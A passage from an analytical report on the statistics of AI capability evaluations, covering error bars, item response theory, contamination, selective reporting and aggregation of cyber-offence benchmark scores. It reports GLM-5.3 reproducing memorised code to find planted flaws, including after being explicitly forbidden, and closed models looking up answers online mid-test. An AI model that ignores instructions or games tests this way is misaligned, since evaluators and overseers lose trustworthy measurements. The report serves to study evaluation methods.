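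Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual one-sided 95% level, because a model with that rate would fail all 41 about 5% of the time. An attacker who tried such a model on 20 similar bugs would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. All 41 bugs are in V8, so if the same V8 defence stopped Kimi K3 every time, the failures would be much weaker evidence about other software.

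The range results are less certain because each model had only ten runs. Kimi K3 completed one, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%, so its true completion rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.057 for the difference between Kimi K3 and the model that finished six times, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This means that if the two models were equally capable, their seven completions in twenty runs would split at least as unevenly as six to one about 5.7% of the time. The p-value is about 0.02 when Kimi K3 is compared with the model that finished seven times.

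These p-values somewhat overstate the evidence. Four closed models had finished the range at least once, and the institutes quote only the best two results, which probably include some luck because each model had only ten runs. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts in an earlier UK AISI test. That is statistically indistinguishable from Kimi K3's one in ten, so someone who counted only completions could rank the two models as equal.

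More runs could settle whether the models differ. If both kept the same success rates over 20 runs each, with 2 completions against 12, the p-value would fall from 0.057 to about 0.002. Ten more runs would cost about $850, based on UK AISI's estimate of $85 per run for Opus 4.6.

The average step reached is more informative than the number of completions because it also counts progress in runs that stop early. But a few runs can have a large effect on an average of ten. If the completed run counts as 32 steps, Kimi K3's other nine runs averaged about 15, compared with 17 for all ten. A reader would need the result of each run to estimate the uncertainty in the gap between 17 and 28.5.

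Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points on ExploitBench, but the certainty of that lead depends on how independent the flags are. If every flag in three runs were independent, the standard error of the lead would be 1.4 points, and the lead would almost certainly not be due to chance. If the flags on each bug were all won or lost together, the standard error would be 9.9 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models bug by bug would reduce the error in either case.

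The better evidence is that the models rank in the same order on other kinds of test. Kimi K3 got further on the cyber range. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it also did better on a suite of long attack challenges, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. On FrontierCyber, a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions. Irregular's tests are stronger evidence than another run of ExploitBench would be, because they use different tasks and come from a different evaluator.

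### A score that moved

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% ± 0.9 on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24.4% in the joint assessment fifteen days later. Both used the same 41 bugs, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the change. If each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce a change of at least 3 points only about 2% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the change.

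Whatever the cause, GLM-5.2's score changed by more than its published error would lead a reader to expect. The change is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2. Combining Kimi K3's score from the joint assessment with GLM-5.2's from CAISI's earlier report would put the lead at 10.8 points instead of 7.8. It is safer to compare scores from the same report, even when two reports share a benchmark and an evaluator.

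The two reports also use different error bars. CAISI's benchmark charts for GLM-5.2 show one standard error, while the joint assessment shows 95% intervals, which are about twice as long for the same data. A reader comparing the charts by eye could think that the joint assessment was much less precise.

Developers often leave out the number of tasks when they compare their own models. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had trained without cyber-related data to limit its hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, and that nobody has independently verified the results. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't tell whether the 9.5-point drop is due to chance. With 100 tasks, the standard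 error of the drop would be 4.9 points, so it might be. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### Few models, many tasks

IRT adds errors of its own, because the software has to estimate the difficulty of every task from the models that attempted it. IRT was designed for exams in which many people answer a modest number of questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have thousands of questions and a few dozen models.

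In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined whether item response theory (IRT) still works under these conditions. They simulated test results under three versions of IRT, using realistic task difficulties and model abilities from six widely used benchmarks. Because they had set the abilities themselves, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but their rankings of models and estimates of individual tasks could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

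One of the four methods trains a neural network to estimate abilities and difficulties. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied a method of this type to 12 models on 11 benchmarks. A short calculation shows why 12 is few. Under one-parameter IRT, the standard error of a task's difficulty is at best:

1 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all models)

Here p is each model's chance of solving the task, and the sum is largest when every chance is 50%. In that case, the error with 12 models is 0.58 units, or about 100 points on CAISI's scale. It would be about 59 points if all 35 models in CAISI's overall fit had attempted the task, and 11 points with 1,000 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 models in their study of safety benchmarks, which would give an error of about 25 points.

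Errors in the estimated difficulty of individual tasks partly cancel out when a model attempts many tasks. They also don't affect the order of models that attempted exactly the same tasks, because one-parameter IRT ranks those models by the number of tasks solved. They matter more for a model like Kimi K3, whose cyber ability UK AISI and CAISI estimated from ExploitBench alone. The other models had also attempted other tasks, so Kimi K3's position depends on how hard the ExploitBench tasks are relative to those, and CAISI's July table has ExploitBench scores for only four models.

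Having only 41 results for Kimi K3 itself adds further error. For a model that solves 32% of a set of equally hard tasks, the 95% margin on CAISI's scale is about 115 points either way with 41 tasks and 43 points with 285. These margins are only a rough guide because ExploitBench gives partial credit, but they show why Kimi K3 has the widest interval on the institutes' chart.

An evaluator who tests only old, weak models and new, strong ones will get poor estimates of the difficulty of tasks in between. Suppose five old models have an ability of 0 and five new ones have an ability of 4. A task with a difficulty of 1.5 would get about 5.5 successes from the ten models, and a task with a difficulty of 2.5 would get about 4.5, so a single lucky success could move the estimated difficulty by a whole unit. If all ten models had an ability of 2, the expected numbers would be 6.2 and 3.8, which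 are easier to tell apart. The tasks with poor estimates are also the ones that would best measure an open-weight model partway between the two groups.

The same shortage of models makes it hard to connect an old version of a test to a new one. Costa examined seven models that METR had tested on both versions of its task-length measure. Gaps between models, counted in doublings of task length, were about 1.2 times as large on the new version (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one model could handle tasks four times as long as another could on the old version, it would handle tasks about 5.3 times as long on the new one. With six or seven shared models, an evaluator can reliably detect an increase in these gaps only if it is about 25% or more. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% increase would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if their scores were as noisy and as widely spread as those of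 the present ones. Choosing shared models that cover the whole range of ability could reduce that number.

### Models that are related to one another

Adding more models helps less if they are closely related. Many entries on public leaderboards are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Twenty variants of one Qwen model may solve a puzzle for the same reason, but ordinary IRT software treats them as twenty independent successes and lowers the puzzle's estimated difficulty. A new GLM model tested only on puzzles like that one would then get an ability estimate that is too low.

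*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how extensive this duplication can be. Of the 1,000 open-weight models it used with the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only 869 were distinct, and those came from 50 combinations of base family and size. The researchers consider the duplication harmless for estimating question difficulty, but not for statistics that count models, so they also reported those statistics with the duplicates removed.

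When they split the models into two random groups of 500 and estimated question difficulty separately for each, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. Both groups probably contained models from the same families, so this agreement shows that the estimates are reliable for this mix of models, but different questions could be hard for a new family with unusual strengths.

Models from different companies can be related too. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true, Kimi K3 and the Claude models may share strengths and weaknesses, and an evaluator who treated them as unrelated would overestimate how much evidence their scores provide.

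To measure how much such background factors affect scores, Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in leaderboard scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture (its basic design), the contributor who submitted it and the type of further training. The benchmark accounted for 43%, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor accounted for about 9%, more than architecture (4%) and type of training (2%) combined. Most of the rest came from interactions between these factors and from unexplained variation. Contributors use different data and training methods, so their 9% is partly a real difference in quality, and it is noise only for someone who wants to know which architecture is best.

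The researchers then ranked the models again by estimated general ability, after adjusting for contributor, size and type of training. The overall order changed moderately, with a correlation of 0.86 between the old and new ranks. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group.

This is a strong reason not to read much into first place on a public leaderboard. It applies less directly to CAISI's comparisons, which involve a few separately developed models that CAISI tested itself. The new ranking also measures general ability instead of average score, so some models probably changed position for that reason. Still, small errors affect the top positions most, because many models are close together there and the winner is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

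### Choosing the formula

The choice of statistical model can also change a comparison, and error bars don't reflect this effect. *Position* (2025) argues that average accuracy and item response theory (IRT) involve different ideas of what capability is. Average accuracy describes how an AI model did on the test, while IRT ability is a hidden quantity that exists only within a particular formula.

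Two models with equal accuracy can therefore get very different ability estimates under a two-parameter formula. Suppose a test has ten equally difficult tasks, five that separate strong models from weak ones sharply (a discrimination of 2) and five that separate them weakly (0.5). Model A solves only the five sharp tasks and Model B only the other five, so both score 50%. One-parameter IRT gives them the same ability. A two-parameter formula with those discriminations gives Model A an ability of 0.86 and Model B −0.86. The gap of 1.7 units would be about 300 points on CAISI's scale.

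CAISI's choice of the simpler formula is reasonable because real results are rarely so lopsided, and 35 models may be too few to estimate discriminations well. An evaluator can still fit both formulas to the same results and report any pair of models whose order changes.

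## What the test tasks cover and miss

Error bars show how much a score might change with other tasks of the same kind, but not whether the evaluator chose the right kind of task or whether the model had already seen the answers. The choice of benchmarks can make a large difference. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model's lag was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and about eight months on CAISI's.

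### Three benchmarks that decide the result

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores below are percentages, and the three mathematics sets share a row.

| Benchmark | Access to tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly predicted) |
| PortBench (translating software) | Not public | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
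| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Three mathematics sets | Public | 96–100 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–97 |

The two-month figure comes from DeepSeek's own results, which put its model about level with Opus 4.6. If the five domains count equally, as they do in CAISI's fit, Opus 4.6 leads by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Leaving out the first three benchmarks in the table, which removes two domains entirely, cuts its lead to 0.6 points. CAISI's results on the other six benchmarks therefore support DeepSeek's claim. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score. The dispute is about whether the first three benchmarks reveal a real weakness.

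### Answers a model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-Bench Verified uses real problems from public code repositories such as Django, where the programmers' fixes are also public. A model that has memorised a fix can pass without working out the problem. If contamination helps every model equally, the models' ranking stays the same, but it distorts the comparison when one developer's training data contained more of the answers.

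*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembering the original code helps, because any difference from it is a likely flaw. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of these runs, the model had already found the flaw and the remembered code only supported its finding, so not all of these successes were false. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, but without a rate for them, it is unclear whether open or closed models gain more from it.

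Cutting off a model's internet access does not stop it from reproducing code it has memorized. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so.

Models with internet access can also look up an answer during the test. On the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task this way and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so, but none among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. These improper successes helped the closed models.

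CAISI finds such cases by having language models read the transcripts alongside the intended solutions and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. It reported the cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. This works when a model visibly downloads an answer or recites code, but it could miss a memorised answer that the model presents as its own reasoning. A more reliable check is to write new tasks of the same type and difficulty and see which models' scores fall.

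### Scores close to the maximum

The three mathematics sets can't show whether GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are nearly equal at mathematics or far apart, because both models scored between 96% and 100% on them. CAISI's overall estimates give GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model solves 96% of a set of equally hard problems, a model with 14 times its odds would solve 99.7%, so even that large a difference would produce a gap of less than 4 points. The actual gaps were 3, 0 and 3 points.

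Benchmark saturation makes weaker models look closer to the frontier than they are. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Harder replacements don't last long. Researchers introduced MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam because earlier tests had become too easy, but by July 2026 CAISI had listed both as historical benchmarks.

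A test can also be too hard to separate models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, so the benchmark could not have ranked them. Including tasks at many levels of difficulty addresses both problems. Evaluators can quickly check a test by counting the tasks that some of the compared models solve and others fail, because only those tasks affect the ranking.

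### Results that developers choose to publish

Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the difference between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a developer publishes only the five benchmarks that most favour its model, the model will appear to lead by about 5 points, even though every published score is accurate.

Nobody has shown that DeepSeek chose its benchmarks this way. Developers also pick well-known tests because customers look for them. Still, leaving out one test can change the impression a report gives. Axios reported that Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but behind both on ExploitBench. Someone who saw only the CyberGym result would think that an open-weight model had taken the lead.

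The best protection against selective reporting is to fix the list of benchmarks before testing and publish every result. CAISI committed to its full suite in advance, and the eight-month figure comes from that suite. However, CAISI's chart of its disagreement with DeepSeek is selective. One half shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek's model lags.

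### Why DeepSeek's model did worse

Contamination could explain why a model does well on public tests and badly on private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower. But OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 32 points lower, so the drop isn't unique to DeepSeek. Either contamination also raised GPT-5.4 mini's public score, or PortBench is much harder for weaker models. Contamination also does little to explain DeepSeek's largest gap with GPT-5.5, which was 39 points on the hacking puzzles, because those puzzles are public.

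DeepSeek may instead have tuned its model to popular benchmarks by training it on many similar tasks. The model would get better at those tasks, but the skill might not carry over to unfamiliar ones. This is harder to detect than contamination because a tuned model can also solve new problems of a familiar type. To detect it, an evaluator would have to test the same skill in an unfamiliar format. PortBench is a rough version of that test for programming, and GPT-5.4 mini's similar drop suggests that DeepSeek's model was no more tuned to popular benchmarks than OpenAI's.

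Weaker general ability fits more of the results. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by the most on the benchmarks where DeepSeek scores lowest, which is where a difference in ability can affect scores most. DeepSeek also scored within 3 points of GPT-5.4 mini on every benchmark outside mathematics that both completed, so a closed American model had trouble with the same tasks. But general ability may not explain everything. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-Bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench, although both test programming. Tuning or faulty tasks that no model can pass could account for some of that difference.

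CAISI's suite may also happen to emphasize tasks this model is weak at. Hacking puzzles clearly belong in a comparison of cyber capability, but the case for abstract reasoning tasks is weaker. UK AISI used different cyber tasks and found the model at least five months behind. That suggests two months is too short for cyber, though it doesn't confirm the eight-month figure for overall ability. Most likely, DeepSeek V4 Pro was generally weaker than its developer's report implied, and saturated or familiar tests hid much of the difference.

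### What a private benchmark hides

PortBench is useful because developers could not have trained on its tasks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers that CAISI controlled, so the tasks didn't pass through DeepSeek's systems. It reached the closed models through cloud services, so those tasks left its control. Those companies may not keep or train on the tasks, but repeated testing is more likely to leak the tasks to them than to DeepSeek. Similarly, ARC-AGI-2's test set is only "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen it.

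Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether PortBench's instructions are clear, whether its hidden tests reject correct programs, or whether its choice of programming languages favours some models. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, but its July report on GLM-5.2 still describes the benchmark in two sentences and doesn't give the number of tasks. In that report, CAISI defines the score as the "maximum percentage" of hidden test cases passed, but doesn't specify whether the maximum is taken over several attempts or over different points in one attempt.

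CAISI's judgement of Z.ai also relies heavily on PortBench. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI replied that the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai can't examine the tasks to assess that result. CAISI could reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer inspect PortBench in confidence, or by publishing old tasks as it replaces them.

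### A government testing a rival's models

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, whereas the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. The trends could differ because the benchmarks do, so the difference alone is not evidence of bias.

The concern about CAISI's incentives is reasonable. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI is also responsible for assessing international AI competition and is industry's main contact in the US government. Both the administration and the companies would welcome a finding that American models lead.

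CAISI's advance commitment answers only part of this criticism, because the original choice of benchmarks could still have been biased. CAISI had already tested earlier DeepSeek models, so it could have known which kinds of task they did poorly on. Outsiders also have to trust that CAISI made the commitment in advance, since it mentions this in a chart caption without linking to a dated list.

Other evidence makes deliberate bias less likely. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it reused eight of the nine benchmarks and left out only ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek's model had done badly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It placed GLM-5.2 favourably on cyber, which agrees with UK AISI's result on short tasks.

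### Predicting the missing results

DeepSeek's partly predicted 32% on the hacking puzzles is known as an imputed score.

Suppose DeepSeek's model had attempted 100 of the 285 puzzles and solved 40. If other models' results show that the remaining 185 puzzles are harder, item response theory might predict that DeepSeek's model would solve 51 of them. The imputed score would be 91 out of 285, or 32%. Reporting 40% would be misleading because the model had attempted the easier puzzles.

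CAISI doesn't report how many puzzles DeepSeek's model attempted or why results for the rest are missing. The prediction assumes that one ability estimate applies to all the puzzles, so it will be wrong if the missing ones involve a skill the model is unusually good or bad at. CAISI's July table repeats the score without a standard error, although it gives one for every other model on that benchmark.

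Even if the true score of DeepSeek's model were 42% rather than the measured 32%, the model would still be 29 points behind GPT-5.5. Its apparent tie with GPT-5.4 mini, which also scored 32%, is much less certain.

### Safe substitutes for dangerous tasks

A test suite can have fresh, well-graded tasks and still omit the skill the evaluation is meant to measure. In its draft guidance, as summarised by Executive Gov, CAISI asks evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether that matches the evaluation's purpose. CAISI also notes that automated benchmarks work less well for changing situations and for tasks that involve people.

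Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that many cyber tests cover tasks only separately, such as writing code or analysing a network. Models often do well on these tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates operational risk. But a model that can solve each task but cannot combine them would look more dangerous in tests of separate tasks than it is.

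Evaluators test for biological and chemical weapons capabilities with proxies, which are safer questions about related knowledge, because they can't ask a model to carry out the harmful task and publish the result. A model that can't answer these questions probably can't carry out the task, but a model could answer them correctly and still be unable to do it.

The best-known public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024. It has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The researchers asked about knowledge close to dangerous work and removed material they considered too sensitive to publish.

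WMDP lets researchers compare models with little effort, but choosing the right answer from four options is much easier than producing a workable plan. The questions do not test whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment, and they cannot measure how much it would help someone with little laboratory experience. They have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. A developer could lower a model's score by leaving biology papers out of its training data, but the model might still help someone who supplied those papers during a conversation.

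CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 have similar gaps. CAISI ran the olympiad questions in FrontierScience but not the set based on parts of real scientific research. On CAISI's private test of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but the test didn't measure accuracy. CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, so an incorrect answer that used them could score well. GLM-5.2 could therefore outscore the American models while knowing less biology.

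### When different suites agree

No suite covers everything, so it helps to see whether another one puts the models in the same order. Irregular tested both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on three of its own suites:

| Suite | Type of task | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Tasks | Short technical problems | Solved at least three | Solved several |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks | No solves | At least one verified solve |
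| FrontierCyber | Open-ended research on real targets | No solves | No verified solves |

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench task in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of an attack but couldn't finish. Kimi K3 was better at keeping track of its progress and recovering from failed approaches. Irregular concludes that open-weight models may be catching up on some long tasks, but it doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts in its account of Kimi K3. Without those figures, "at least one solve" is a weak measure, because more attempts make a solve more likely. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each.

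Irregular ranked the two models in the same order as UK AISI and CAISI did on ExploitBench and the cyber range. This agreement is not strong evidence by itself, because three unrelated suites would agree a quarter of the time if the models were equally capable and each suite put one ahead at random. Agreement on a longer list is stronger evidence, because two suites would put five models in the same order by chance only 1 time in 120.

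The suites also have to test different skills. ExploitBench tests attacks on one browser component, while CyScenarioBench and the cyber range test long attacks on networks. Agreement between them makes it unlikely that Kimi K3 leads only because it was trained for one kind of task. It isn't evidence about skills that none of the three test, such as deceiving an employee or avoiding an active defender.

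Irregular and UK AISI also found the same weakness in GLM-5.2. In Irregular's tests, it matched closed models such as Opus 4.6 in technical skill on short tasks but did worse than them on CyScenarioBench. It likewise fell further behind on UK AISI's cyber range. Because the two evaluators used different tasks, this shared finding is more informative than agreement on an overall ranking.

The models rank differently on other tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test by the security company A Security, which generated new web applications and planted 14 flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models, each found 86% per run. Contamination can't easily explain the result, because the applications were new.

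However, the lead is small, at 7 percentage points or about one flaw in 14, and each model had only three runs. The company tested no Anthropic models. It ran every model inside its own four-agent system and supplied 100 leads to investigate, so the models did not have to plan an attack from the start. A model that struggles with long attacks could do well under those conditions. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that closed models are better at exploit development and long attacks, but it counts against any claim that they are better at every kind of cyber task.

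## One score or a profile of scores

An evaluator can report the results of several tests side by side, as a profile, or combine them into one number. A single number lets readers rank models, draw a trend line and calculate a lag. It is adequate when the tests rank the models in the same order, or when everyone agrees on how much each test should count. Otherwise it can hide the difference that matters most for a particular decision.

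### When one model is ahead on everything

One model dominates another if it is at least as capable on every entry in the profile and more capable on at least one. The full results table in CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 has some clear examples. The scores are percentages with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
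| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (partly predicted) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
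| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME (maths) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| PUMaC (maths) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT (maths) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

GPT-5.5 dominates GLM-5.2 because it scores higher on all nine benchmarks. Any weighted average of these scores puts GPT-5.5 ahead, so a single score preserves their order. GPT-5.5 also dominates DeepSeek V4 Pro on the eight benchmarks they share, despite a tie on PUMaC.

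Applied strictly, the definition of dominance lets one small loss decide the result. Mythos Preview beats GLM-5.2 on eight benchmarks, including ExploitBench, where it leads by 36 points, but doesn't dominate it because it scores 2.8 points lower on SMT. The standard error of that gap is 3.6 points, so the loss could easily be luck. It makes more sense to ignore losses within the standard error.

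Developers already compare new models with ones that evaluators have tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes these comparisons as "relative capability assessments". If a new model scores consistently lower than the tested one on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may infer that it poses less biological risk.

That inference works only if people can get similar help from both models. GLM-5.2 scores below GPT-5.5 on everything in the table, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without a company's filters. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told reporters "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". GLM-5.2 never refused a request in SaferAI's tests.

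### Which reversals are real

Two models show a reversal if each outscores the other on a different benchmark. Before treating a reversal as real, a reader should check that each gap is at least about twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap in points | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview minus GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench | +16.5 | 1.6 |
| Mythos Preview minus GPT-5.5 | CTF-Archive | −4.9 | 3.9 |
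| GPT-5.5 minus Opus 4.8 | CTF-Archive | +22.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 minus Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Verified | −6.1 | 2.3 |
| GLM-5.2 minus DeepSeek V4 Pro | PortBench | −2.1 | 7.0 |

In the table's best-known reversal, between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, only one of the two leads is established. Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench by ten times the error, although that error is probably underestimated because the flags for each bug are not independent. GPT-5.5 leads on the hacking puzzles by only 1.3 times the error, which could be due to chance, and checking that would require results for each puzzle.

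The reversal between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is better supported. GPT-5.5 is far ahead on hacking puzzles, and Opus 4.8 is ahead on software repair by 2.6 times the error. If the two models were equally good at software repair, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time. But across nine benchmarks, the chance of finding at least one such gap by luck is about 8%.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too close to rank on any entry. GLM-5.2 leads on six of their eight shared benchmarks, but every gap with a known error is less than twice that error. On the seven benchmarks with errors for both models, GLM-5.2's average lead is 0.6 points, with an error of 1.4. CAISI's overall estimates nevertheless place GLM-5.2 near GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro near GPT-5, which is four months older. The difference in these estimates may come from the hacking puzzles, older benchmarks that also count towards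 the estimates, or changes between the May and July sets of benchmarks.

### Choosing weights

When each model leads on at least one benchmark, their overall order depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. On the two cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on one and trails it by 4.9 on the other, a set of hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 has the higher combined score only if the puzzles get more than 77% of the weight. Counting every task equally gives them 87%, which is why that method put GPT-5.5 first.

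Publishing this break-even weight is often more useful than a ranking. Someone who thinks exploit development deserves at least a quarter of the weight can conclude that Mythos Preview is ahead without settling on an exact weight.

Another way to combine results is to count how many benchmarks each model wins. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 on five of the nine benchmarks in the table and loses on the other four. Counting wins avoids averaging percentages that measure different things, but it ignores the size of each win, and none of GPT-5.5's four wins is clearly outside the margin of error.

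Voting can also fail to produce an order. Suppose three tests rank models A, B and C as follows:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | A | B | C |
| Puzzles | B | C | A |
| Cyber range | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every model loses to another. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which applies voting theory to benchmarks, shows that majority voting still gives a consistent order in many realistic cases.

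Close votes are easy to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats models as candidates and tasks as voters, and analyses what happens when a developer trains on some of the benchmark data to raise its model's ranking. In a 5–4 vote, the developer needs to change the result of only one benchmark. A reader with the separate scores might notice a suspicious rise in one of them that the overall ranking would hide.

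A combined score can also hide why risk is changing. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, tracks 15 developers' models and reports separate Risk Indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index for cyber offence rose by 31%, which could mean that models became more capable or that their safeguards got worse. The separate capability and safety scores make the first explanation more likely, since models that reason at length were far more capable than others but had roughly the same safety scores. Concordia AI also lists the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This identifies the most dangerous models without deciding how much each score should count.

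### Averages inside a single benchmark

Each score in a profile may itself be a weighted average. CAISI's ExploitBench score is the percentage of flags a model captures. Lee and Brumley group the sixteen flags into five stages, so a stage with more flags counts more toward the score. Two flags are for running the faulty code, three for triggering the bug, four for controlling memory inside the browser engine's protective sandbox, five for reaching memory outside it, and two for taking control of the program.

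If all sixteen flags are available for every bug, a model that triggers every bug but achieves nothing more would score 31%, about the same as Kimi K3's 32%. Achieving arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on every bug would add only 6 percentage points.

The leading models differ much more in their counts for each stage than in their overall scores. CAISI used automatic reminders that prompt a model to keep working, so the closest match is the runs in which Lee and Brumley also used them. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model captured at least one flag from each stage in three runs.

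| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 38 | 32 |
| Controls memory inside the sandbox | 37 | 22 |
| Reaches memory outside it | 27 | 1 |
| Takes control of the program | 16 | 0 |

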